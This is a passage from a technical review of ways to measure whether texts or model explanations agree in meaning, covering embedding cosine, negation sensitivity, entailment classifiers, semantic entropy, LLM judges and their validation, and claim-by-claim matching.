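Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain with a little algebra why a cosine can be high for opposite meanings. They are concerned with social scientists who use distances between embeddings as measures of novelty, creativity or bias. Suppose that an embedding consists of two separate parts, a vector c for the concept of interest and a vector z for everything else, such as topic, style and length. They call the second part nuisance. For two texts i and j the cosine is then

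cos = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / [√(|cᵢ|² + |zᵢ|²) × √(|cⱼ|² + |zⱼ|²)].

In an invented case where the concept part always has length 1 and the nuisance part length 3, each square root is √(1 + 9) = √10, so the denominator is 10. Two texts with opposite concept parts and identical nuisance parts then have a similarity of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, while two texts with the same concept part and unrelated nuisance parts have a similarity of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. A and C are roughly like the first pair, and A and B are somewhat like the second, although A and B share a topic.

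The opposites score higher than the two texts that agree whenever the nuisance part is more than about 1.4 times as long as the concept part. If it is k times as long, the cosine is (k² − 1)/(k² + 1) for the opposites and 1/(k² + 1) for the texts that agree, so the opposites score higher once k² exceeds 2. Using the straight-line distance between the vectors instead of the cosine does not help. In the invented case, where k = 3, the squared distance is 4 for the opposites and 18 for the texts that agree.

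Real embeddings do not come in two labelled parts, and Li and colleagues argue that training on text alone cannot be relied on to produce such parts. If two independent hidden factors, concept and topic, generate all texts and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, then rotating the two axes gives a new pair of factors, each a mixture of concept and topic. The new pair accounts for the texts equally well, so the texts provide no basis for preferring the unmixed pair. The argument assumes training without labels, so it applies less directly to encoders trained on paraphrase pairs. Those pairs indicate which differences matter, but only to whoever chose them.

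The paper's remedies all add information from outside the encoder. A researcher can replace names with placeholders or extract only the relevant passages before embedding a text. In counterfactual neutralisation, a language model rewrites the text to remove the concept but keep the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten version's score from the original's. For the spoons, the rewrite might mention metal, hands and heat without saying why the spoon feels cold. The paper also proposes a protocol for validating such measures, since cosine similarity may not track even a perfectly isolated concept.

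### Do embeddings register negation?

Many researchers believe that embeddings cannot represent the word "not", and a fair amount of evidence supports this. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) used negations or antonyms to make contradictory versions of a few sentences. Every model they tried gave a sentence and its contradiction a higher average cosine similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. They did not test for statistical significance because the sample was so small.

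Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found the same pattern in newer encoders. In one example, people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", at 0.96 out of 1. The encoder gte-base gave that paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 with the original, but gave the negated original 0.94. All but one of the nine encoders in the example scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the other scored them equally. The full results were less extreme, with eight recent encoders scoring the paraphrase higher than the negation 77% of the time on average, across about 550 similar pairs from the same benchmark.

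In all these comparisons, the negated sentence keeps nearly every word of the original, while the paraphrase changes several. This is a weakness because an encoder that represents "not" correctly could fail in the same way if it is also sensitive to wording.

### An audit that holds wording fixed

Frias designed a test to separate the two explanations. It covered two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each task had ten original sentences, and each original had four variants, which combined the same or the opposite meaning with high or low word overlap. That gives 80 pairs in all. The spoon explanations can illustrate the design, with A as the original:

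| | High word overlap with A | Low word overlap with A |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | A with "faster" changed to "quicker" | B |
| Opposite meaning | C, which is A with "faster" changed to "slower" | B with the final "quickly" changed to "slowly" |

A test built from naturally written sentences compares only two of the four cells, C and B, and the variant closer in meaning has less word overlap. The balanced test compares variants within a column, where word overlap is about the same.

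The audit tested nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, on both tasks, for a total of 18 results. Under the natural design, AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of them, meaning that every reversal scored above every faithful rewrite, and no higher than 0.040 in the other five. Under the balanced design, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median above 0.7 on both tasks, so the apparent inversion had come from the choice of sentences.

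Some encoders did quite well when reversals and paraphrases both overlapped heavily with the original. A BGE model scored 0.900 on one task and 0.790 on the other, and a model called mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. At equal overlap, a reversal moved the embedding further than a paraphrase did in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the belief that embeddings cannot represent negation rests partly on tests that confused negation with wording. Frias made the same mistake during the study, and for a while held as a main finding that reversals move embeddings less than restatements, based on a comparison that had not matched the overlap.

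Cosine nevertheless follows wording more closely than meaning. All nine configurations separated high from low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. The overlap levels were far apart by design, and AUROC dropped to between 0.62 and 0.93 when the gap was narrower. Natural texts also contain one-word reversals and thorough rewrites, which makes them more like the first test than the second. An AUROC of 0.000 may therefore be a realistic estimate of how cosine performs on edited text, even though it poorly describes what the embeddings contain.

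Two models writing independently will seldom produce near-copies with one word reversed, so most pairs of their explanations probably belong in the low-overlap column, whether or not they agree. Near-copies are more likely when one model answers the same prompt twice or when two models follow a template.

### Cut-offs and attempted repairs

Many programs turn the cosine into a yes-or-no decision with a cut-off. The best cut-off in the audit depended on the wording, differing by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.264) between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. A program that uses only the cosine cannot adjust for overlap. Frias also tried five cut-offs from real software, between 0.30 and 0.95. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of matches accepted and the share of non-matches rejected, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700, compared with 0.5 for a program that accepts everything.

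One working system had a "drift guard" meant to stop rewritten instructions that had changed in meaning. It accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity above 0.60. It stopped none of 56 harmful changes, all of which scored at least 0.832. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. A stricter cut-off would not have separated the harmful changes from faithful rewrites, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in the same range, between 0.869 and 0.993.

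The audit tested three repairs that seemed reasonable, using the project's own set of instructions and a second set from a separate writing session. Switching to the encoder that had looked best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second. A formula that combined cosine with Jaccard overlap gave 0.750 and then 0.533. A classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), which processes both texts together, had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71). The second and third repairs would have looked effective if they had been tested only on the project's own instructions.

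The evidence is weak in places. Each cell of the design has ten pairs per task, and most of the confidence intervals for single results include 0.5. One person labelled the pairs, and one language model generated them under one operator. The pairs are short software and clinical instructions, not explanations. The second set of instructions had only 40 items, and its separate "author" was another session, not another person. The contrast between the two test designs is large enough that it would probably hold despite these limitations, but the ranking of particular encoders might change.

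### Where the signal goes

Adding "not" to a phrase can change its embedding in a consistent way while hardly changing the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined this in encoders that match text with images. It subtracted the vector for a phrase such as "X" from the vector for "not X". The difference was about 31% as long as the embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the differences. But two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, so "X" and "not X" still score as very similar.

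*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for encoders that match text with sound. Changing "with" to "with no" before the name of a sound moved the text's embedding only 30% as far as replacing the sound with another. The two results are compatible, since a signal can be both consistent and weak, but neither comes from an encoder made for comparing sentences.

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tested whether sentence encoders separate negations from small edits that preserve meaning. Some encoders separated the two groups well, but for others the groups overlapped almost completely. Separation was worse for longer sentences, which is worrying for long reasoning traces.

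### Encoders trained to separate contradictions

The most direct remedy is to train on contradictions. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, took 31,000 sentences and had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions and two hedged ones ("probably", "it is unclear if") of each. They then trained an MPNet encoder to place each sentence near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Training lowered the first to 0.39 and raised the second to 0.85.

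On NevIR, a search benchmark whose paired documents differ by a negation, the score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, where guessing gives 25%. The encoder became worse at ordinary search, and its score on a standard set of retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. This makes sense because a search engine should find documents about a topic whether they affirm or deny a claim about it. Truong and colleagues also gave the NevIR documents to Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, and asked it directly which one was more relevant. It scored 74.0% without special training.

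Without changing the encoder, Cao modified cosine similarity to give more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, where guessing gives 33%, this raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 75% after training on 1,000 examples. The gain supports the view that much of the information was already in the embeddings. However, weights learned from simple negations added only about two points on the harder benchmark.

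In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) further trained BERT and RoBERTa on negation and reported improvements on nine benchmarks. Their largest example is a question-answering dataset, so it is unclear how much cosine similarities between sentence embeddings would improve.

The newest of these encoders also takes the question as input. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) check whether several answers from one model agree, because disagreement is a sign that the model is unsure. A general-purpose encoder gave an average cosine of 0.91 between correct answers and copies of them with the key fact changed. To train their own encoder, they sampled many answers to each question and had another model mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Two correct answers counted as a match, and a correct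 and an incorrect one as a mismatch. Using this encoder in existing methods for detecting uncertainty improved 120 of 126 test results, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

This encoder would need to be trained on pairs labeled by cause before anyone used it on explanations. Its current training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. That is reasonable for "Paris" and "It's Paris", but it would also place all four spoon explanations close together, including the two that get the cause wrong.

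### Cosine scores in a study of explanations

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) is an example of how researchers often use these scores. Seven language models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, graded emails written by 30 American students of Chinese and gave a rationale for each grade. The researchers embedded the rationales with Sentence-BERT, an encoder made for comparing sentences, and computed the cosine similarity between each model's rationale and a human grader's rationale for the same email. They interpret a high cosine as strong agreement between the rationales.

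When a model and the human gave the same grade, the average cosine ranged from 0.433 for GPT-4 to 0.597 for o1. For six of the seven models, the average was higher when the grades differed by one point, although the discussion says that similarity was "consistently higher" when the grades matched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 0.574 to 0.622, and GPT-3.5's from 0.460 to 0.544. The groups are small, and one of the six increases is based on a single email, so the figures don't establish that disagreement makes rationales more alike. They also don't show that matching grades go with matching reasons. GPT-4o agreed best with the human's grades, but its rationales had a lower average cosine than those of o1, whose grades agreed much less.

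How the texts were prepared may have contributed to this. The researchers deleted stop words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", so a remark and its negation could have been identical when encoded. They also deleted all non-English characters, including any Chinese phrases that a rationale quoted from the student's email. The second human grader's rationales were unavailable, so the researchers could not measure how similar two people's rationales would be. Hua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of method and warn against generalising from it.

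*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) took more care with the encoder's scale. It compared 15,000 short case descriptions that ten models wrote under three kinds of instruction, then repeated the analysis with a second encoder. The second encoder gave higher average cosines throughout, but the order of the three conditions stayed the same. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on the size of the differences between conditions rather than on the averages. This accounts for the encoder's scale, but the differences could still come from wording or style.

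## Entailment classifiers and language models as judges of sameness

An encoder converts each explanation into a vector separately, so a word in one text cannot affect how the encoder handles the other. Entailment classifiers and LLM judges (large language models prompted to compare two texts) take both texts as a single input, so either can in principle recognise that "faster" in explanation A of the cold spoon conflicts with "slower" in explanation C. A classifier returns one of three fixed labels, while an LLM judge follows the researcher's instructions.

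### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier automates the work of annotators in natural language inference. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1. With A as the premise and C as the hypothesis, a good classifier might return 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. Most programs then keep only the most probable label.

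One text can entail another without the reverse being true, so researchers testing for sameness run the classifier twice, swapping the premise and the hypothesis. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) states the usual rule that two outputs are equivalent if each entails the other.

Researchers began applying this rule to the outputs of language models in work on uncertainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted to measure how unsure a model is of its answer. Variation in wording is a poor guide, because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways. Their measure, semantic entropy, first samples several answers to the same question. It then uses two-way entailment to sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy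 of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c.

Suppose a model is asked ten times whether the metal spoon is colder than the wooden one, and gives ten differently worded, equally probable answers. The entropy of the wordings is log 10, or about 2.30 using natural logarithms. The semantic entropy is 0.67 if six answers mean "no" and four mean "yes", and 0 if all ten mean "no".

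Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used this approach in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect confabulations, their term for outputs that are both arbitrary and incorrect. It works because arbitrary answers tend to change from one sample to the next. The method will miss a mistake that a model repeats every time, because the semantic entropy is then low.

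### How the grouping works

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the grouping as greedy. A greedy program takes the answers one at a time and puts each into the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. To save time, the program can compare each new answer with just one member of each group.

This shortcut can make a model's apparent certainty depend on the order of its answers, because the classifier's verdicts need not be transitive. Suppose a classifier labels answers X and Y as equivalent, and also Y and Z, but not X and Z. A program that starts with Y and compares the others with it will put all three in one group, with an entropy of 0. If it starts with X, it will leave Z out and form two groups, with an entropy of 0.64 if the answers are equally probable.

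The same paper compared automatic groupings of answers with a human rater's. It reports six results for each method, on scales where 1 is a perfect match. An LLM asked about entailment scored between 0.71 and 0.86, an entailment classifier between 0.61 and 0.89, and a method that grouped answers by their embeddings between 0.60 and 0.88. No method was best on all six. The entailment test had no clear advantage over embeddings on this material, perhaps because sampled answers to a question seldom include the pairs that embeddings handle worst, which are nearly identical except for one word that reverses the meaning.

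### What the rule gives for explanations

The table applies the two-way rule to three pairs of spoon explanations. Explanation E is A followed by a sentence about metal railings and tiled floors. A careful reader would give the labels shown, but an actual classifier might give different ones.

| Pair | First entails second? | Second entails first? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (same cause, other words) | nearly, but B adds that the difference is large | nearly, but B does not mention room temperature | depends on how strict the classifier is |
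| A–C (one word reversed) | no, they contradict | no, they contradict | different |
| A–E (one remark added) | no, neutral | yes | different |

The rule separates A from C, which word overlap and cosine similarity fail to do. But it also separates A from E, and may separate A from B. If a program records only whether a pair passed, its output doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a harmless extra sentence. Keeping both labels for each pair does. "Contradiction" in either direction indicates a conflict, while entailment in one direction and "neutral" in the other indicates that one text says more.

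A looser rule would accept any pair in which at least one text entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups A with E, but it also lets a vague explanation match many different explanations. "Metal and wood carry heat away from the hand at different rates" follows from both A and C, so it would match both, even though A and C contradict each other.

The strict rule also misses more matches as texts get longer, because every claim in each text has to follow from the other text. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. Two one-claim answers would then match 90% of the time, but two explanations with ten claims each would match only 36% of the time. Semantic entropy is mostly used on short answers, where this matters little. For reasoning traces, the strict rule would probably put nearly every trace in its own group.

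*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) objects that the rule is all-or-nothing. In one of its examples, two answers correctly describe what happens when ice is heated but fail the test because they present the information in different orders. The paper instead proposes averaging the cosine similarity between all pairs of answers. This gives partial credit to near matches but also gives high scores to reversals such as A and C. The classifiers also have weaknesses. The one Frias tried as a repair for cosine similarity did little better than guessing on a second set of instructions.

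### Combining similarity with a penalty for contradiction

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, using embeddings to find corresponding sentences and a classifier to check whether they conflict. It compares explanations by 21 models with those of bioengineering experts, who wrote multiple-choice questions and explained why each of the four options was right or wrong. Each model first chose an answer and then, in a separate request, explained all four options.

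To compare an expert's explanation with a model's, the program splits both into sentences and matches them greedily by cosine, as BERTScore does with tokens. Coverage is the average best match for the expert's sentences, and precision is the same average for the model's. The program combines the two into F1, and an entailment classifier then estimates the probability that each matched pair of sentences contradict each other. The final score is

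score = F1 × (1 − contradiction),

where "contradiction" is the average of those probabilities.

The penalty can correct the ranking of the spoon explanations, as an example with invented numbers shows. A and C are one sentence each. If their cosine is 0.95 and the classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.9, C's score is 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10. If B's two sentences have cosines of 0.5 and 0.7 with A, coverage is 0.7, precision is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.65. With an average contradiction probability of 0.05, B's score is about 0.61, so B now ranks above C.

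The penalty weakens in longer texts because it is an average. Suppose two ten-sentence explanations are identical except that one sentence has its meaning reversed, with the same cosine and contradiction probability as before. F1 is 0.995 and the average contradiction is 0.09, which gives a score of 0.91. If the reversed sentence states the cause, the explanations disagree about the main point and still get a high score. Using the largest contradiction probability instead of the average would prevent this, but a single classifier error could then give a good match a low score.

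Ye and colleagues also point out that the classifier labels a claim found in only one of the texts as neutral, not contradictory, so it does not penalise a model for inventing one. They note that sentence embeddings are largely insensitive to the size of numbers and to the direction of quantitative claims. They have not yet compared the score with human ratings of explanations, and they warn that length and formatting may affect the score.

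The most accurate models generally scored near 0.5. Some of the Qwen models had lower average scores than other models with similar accuracy, so models that chose the right answer about equally often did not always explain it equally like an expert. But each figure averages the scores for all four options. A model that chose wrongly could still score well on the two options that both it and the expert rejected, so the average is hard to interpret as agreement about the answer.

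The study's scores for research abstracts give some idea of what 0.5 means on this scale, though abstracts are a different kind of text. The same formula gave an average of 0.22 for pairs of abstracts from different subfields and 0.43 for pairs from different papers on the same research question. One of the latter pairs scored 0.50. Two texts can therefore score about 0.5 because they share a subject, even if they don't report the same finding.

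### Deferring to a larger model when smaller ones disagree

Agreement in meaning also has a practical use in cascades, which send a question to cheap models first and to a larger, more expensive one only if necessary. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) uses agreement between several cheap models as a sign that their answer is good enough. If their answers mean the same thing, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the larger model.

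In tests of models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, agreement was a better sign of reliability than the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. The cascades matched or surpassed the large model's quality at 40% of the cost and cut the delay by up to 60%. The method needs only the models' text, so it also works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are not available.

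Treating A and E as different adds the cost of running a larger model unnecessarily, while treating A and C as the same may give the user a wrong explanation. A fairly strict test is therefore acceptable in a cascade, but it would bias a study estimating how often models agree.

Agreement is also less useful when models make the same mistakes. In BioEVAL, a majority vote among the three most accurate models got 90.0% of the questions right, the same as the best model alone. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the strongest models' tendency to miss the same questions. A cascade built on such models would accept their shared errors.

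### Asking a language model to judge

The main advantage of an LLM judge is that the researcher can state the criterion in words. For the spoons, the researcher might ask whether both explanations give the same cause for the cold feeling. The judge can answer yes or no, rate the pair on a scale, sort a longer list of explanations into groups, or pick the odd one out of three.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, used a yes-or-no judge to check whether a reworded question kept its meaning. Their prompt requires the original and reworded questions to entail each other, and adds conditions in everyday terms. The reworded question must have the same correct answer, and must not leave out key information or add irrelevant information. This is more flexible than the strict rule, but the judge has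 to decide what counts as "key" or "irrelevant". For example, the prompt does not settle whether the remark about railings and floors in E is irrelevant.

Another problem with a single scale is that a low score may mean either that two answers conflict or that they are about different things. *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. The researchers showed 20 dashcam clips to ten drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten vision-language models, which process images or video as well as text. Each answered 20 questions about every clip, such as why the car was braking or whether pedestrians could safely cross. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then compared the answers in two stages.

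In the first stage, the judge decides whether two answers are comparable. "Turning right" and "moving forward" are comparable because they are competing descriptions of the same movement. "Accelerating" and "the car is black" are not, and neither is any pair in which one person answers and the other cannot tell. In the second stage, the judge scores the comparable pairs:

- **+2:** the same core conclusion, even if one answer is more specific
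- **+1:** the same core conclusion, but one answer adds a separate fact
- **−1:** agreement about the object or action, but not about its degree
- **−2:** a direct contradiction

The 30 respondents form 435 pairs, and each block has 100 items (five questions about each of 20 clips), which gives 43,500 comparisons per block. In the three blocks that the judge scored, 79% to 85% of comparisons passed the first stage. Reporting this share alongside the average score lets a reader distinguish respondents who disagree from respondents who talk about different things. The share also matters when a model often replies that it cannot tell. Those replies drop out of its average, so the model could appear to agree with people very well just because it answers only the easy questions.

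The instructions also specify how much an added detail lowers the score, which the two-way rule leaves to the classifier. "A vehicle" and "a red Toyota" count as a full match, while "red" and "red, and the road is wet" get +1. On this scale, A and B should get +2, and A and E should get +1.

The score for the reversed pair is less certain. One of the prompt's examples gives −1 to "moving fast" and "moving slowly" because they differ in degree. A and C differ by "faster" and "slower", so a judge following that example might also give them −1, although the change reverses the cause. And if the question was whether the metal spoon feels colder, the prompt's rule that the core conclusion has priority would give every pair +2. Cespedes and colleagues designed the scale for answers, so anyone using it for explanations would need to tell the judge to compare the reasons.

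The remaining block of questions asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Cespedes and colleagues left it out of this analysis because the judge often gave different scores to identical pairs of numbers in different runs. They could compare the numbers by subtraction instead. Free text has no such alternative, so a judge should be run more than once on some pairs to check that its scores are stable.

### How closely judges match people

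Researchers usually validate a judge by having people label a sample of the same pairs. Sharma and colleagues gave two annotators 150 examples and the judge's own instructions. Cohen's kappa was 0.680 between the judge and one annotator, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

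This is a good result, but the judge can still be wrong. Suppose two people each label 90% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. On yes-or-no questions they will agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other is therefore probably about as error-prone as one person. Kappas in the 0.6s also suggest that the instructions left some cases open, which a better judge cannot fix.

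In Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, the judge counts how many of five replies to a question about an image have the same meaning as a chosen reply. Two experts labelled 100 such lists and resolved their differences by discussion. The judge's count matched theirs exactly on 66% of the lists and was within one on 91%. The weighted kappa was 0.79, which looks better than 66% because the quadratic weighting penalizes small errors lightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, an error of one point counts only a sixteenth as much as an error of four. That is reasonable if a rough count is enough, but less reassuring for deciding whether a particular pair matches, since the judge can also reach the right count with the wrong replies.

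The Robusto-2 judge did worse, especially in its first stage.

| Study | What the judge decided | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | whether two questions are equivalent | 150 examples, two annotators | kappa 0.680 and 0.639 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | how many of five replies share a meaning | 100 lists, consensus of two experts | 66% exact, weighted kappa 0.79 |
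| Cespedes and colleagues, first stage | whether two answers are comparable | 73 pairs, one annotator | 75% exact, kappa 0.39 |
| Cespedes and colleagues, second stage | how far they agree | same sample | weighted kappa 0.58, or 0.50 for agree against disagree |

The first-stage figures show that a raw percentage can make agreement look stronger than it is. Agreement on 75% of pairs with a kappa of 0.39 implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 59%. These estimates are also rather imprecise, since they come from 73 pairs and one annotator, and they don't show how well two people would have agreed on the same task.

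The kappas in the table can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks, scales and samples differ. All three studies tested judges only on short questions and replies, where a judge has few chances to miss a contradiction. A researcher comparing reasoning traces would therefore need to validate the judge again on longer explanations.

### High agreement can hide missed cases

A judge can agree with people on almost every item and still miss most of the items it is meant to find. Tang and Qu (2026) give an example in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where the test's author intends one to be acceptable and the other not. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the author, so the labels need checking, and Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do it.

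Tang and Qu's English data had 348 pairs, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence the author intended. Three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, also judged which sentence in each pair was better. To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu drew small panels from the human judges and used the remaining judges as the standard.

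| Who chose the better sentence | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority | Share of doubtful labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Panel of five people | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| The three language models | 0.937 to 0.953 | 0.09 to 0.20 |

Every model beat a panel of five people on overall agreement, but each caught less than half as many of the doubtful labels as one person did. This is possible because 329 of the 348 labels had majority support. A program that accepted every label without reading the sentences would agree with people on about 95% of the pairs and catch none of the doubtful ones.

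Having the models rate each sentence separately helped only partly. They caught 38% to 52% of the doubtful labels but also produced many more false alarms. These percentages are uncertain because there were only 19 doubtful pairs. Tang and Qu had planned a test of whether a model could replace three people, and they describe the result as a weak pass. On a larger French dataset, the models caught 38% to 46%, closer to the 50% that one person caught.

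Judging grammar is a different task from judging explanations, so the shares may not carry over, but the same arithmetic applies. If 95 of every 100 pairs of explanations share a cause, a judge that always returns "same" will be right 95% of the time without detecting any disagreements. A validation should therefore report what share of the non-matching pairs the judge caught and what share of its "different" verdicts were correct. It also needs enough non-matching pairs to estimate these shares, which usually means adding some on purpose.

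Different language models also tended to go wrong on the same sentences. Tang and Qu gave the same pairs to ten smaller language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the smaller models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main model filter had flagged than on those it had accepted. Using a second model to check the first will therefore catch fewer mistakes than two independent checks would.

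### Judges score similar models higher

Shared errors matter even more when a judge evaluates models that resemble it. Earlier work showed that models favour their own outputs, and many leaderboards respond by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour other models similar to themselves, so leaving out the judge is not enough.

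One study had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. It used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

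Much of the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it receives could be legitimate, since accurate models resemble an accurate judge and also deserve higher marks. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

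The effect of similarity was larger for small judges than for large ones. All nine judges date from 2024, so current models may show a smaller effect. The effect may also depend on whether the judge has something to check answers against. In a separate task, Sharma and colleagues had a Gemini model judge whether answers were faithful to a supplied passage. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators about equally well for answers from Gemini (kappas of 0.834 and 0.885) and from GPT-5-nano (0.809 and 0.813).

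Goel and colleagues studied judgements of correctness, not sameness. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it will tend to accept mistakes that it would make itself. A judge of sameness has both texts in front of it and needs fewer outside facts, but it still has to fill in unstated steps and decide which differences matter. It could plausibly do this more generously for a text that resembles its own, though their experiment does not measure this directly.

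Robusto-2 offers more direct evidence, though it is hard to interpret. The judge was a Qwen model, and two of the ten vision-language models came from the same family. Average agreement between people and models was 0.218 on the scale from −2 to +2, but fell to −0.004 without the Qwen family. Cespedes and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent agreement came from the overlap between the judge's family and the models'.

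The drop would be expected from a biased judge, but it could also occur if the Qwen models really did answer more like people. Removing the models can't show which explanation is right, but scoring the same answers with a judge from another family could. The size of the drop is also uncertain. Elsewhere the study reports average agreement with people of 0.36 for the two Gemini models and −0.04 for the open models, which gives an overall average of about 0.04, not 0.218, if all ten models count equally. Answer length does not seem to be the cause. The models wrote longer answers than people did, but the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the judge's score.

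A judge's modest bias toward its own model family could create an apparent difference between families where none exists. Suppose 40% of pairs match, whichever models wrote them, and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 10% of non-matching pairs when neither text comes from its own family, measured agreement will be 42%. If it accepts 25% of non-matching pairs when one text comes from its family, measured agreement will be 51%. A reader might conclude from the nine-point difference that the judge's family explains things more like other models do.

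The simplest precaution is to use a judge from outside all the families under comparison, or to use several judges from different companies and check whether the conclusions hold for each. Models from different developers can still be similar, so neither option guarantees independence. The human-labelled sample should therefore include non-matching pairs both with and without a text from the judge's family. A higher average score for pairs that include the family's texts might reflect real agreement, but a higher rate of false matches on those pairs is evidence of bias.

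## Matching explanations claim by claim and step by step

A researcher can compare two explanations by splitting each into parts, matching the parts and counting the matches. This shows which parts agree, which a single score for the whole explanations doesn't. The parts are usually claims in a short explanation and steps in a reasoning trace, where their order may also matter.

### Precision, recall and F1 for claims

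This method counts matching claims the way ROUGE counts matching words. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) counts answers this way for questions with several correct answers, such as which teams Lionel Messi has played for. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gives, and F1 is their harmonic mean. In a comparison of two explanations, the claims in one serve as the correct answers, and a person or a model decides which claims in the other match them.

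Explanation A of the cold spoon contains three claims. B matches two of them, omits the one about the skin, and adds none of its own. With A as the reference, recall is 2/3, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Even here the matching takes some judgement, because B's "equally warm" is weaker than A's "at room temperature". If a strict matcher rejected that pair, F1 would fall to 0.4.

The table compares four explanations with A.

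| Compared with A | Claims | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (same cause, other words) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| E (one remark added) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C (one word reversed) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D (different cause) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This order is sensible, but B ranks above C only because B is shorter. Each matches two of A's claims, and C scores lower because it has a third claim that doesn't match. If B also included the claim that steel is a metal, its F1 would drop to 0.67, the same as C's. Subtracting a point for each contradiction would lower C's precision, recall and F1 to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

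### Deciding what counts as one claim

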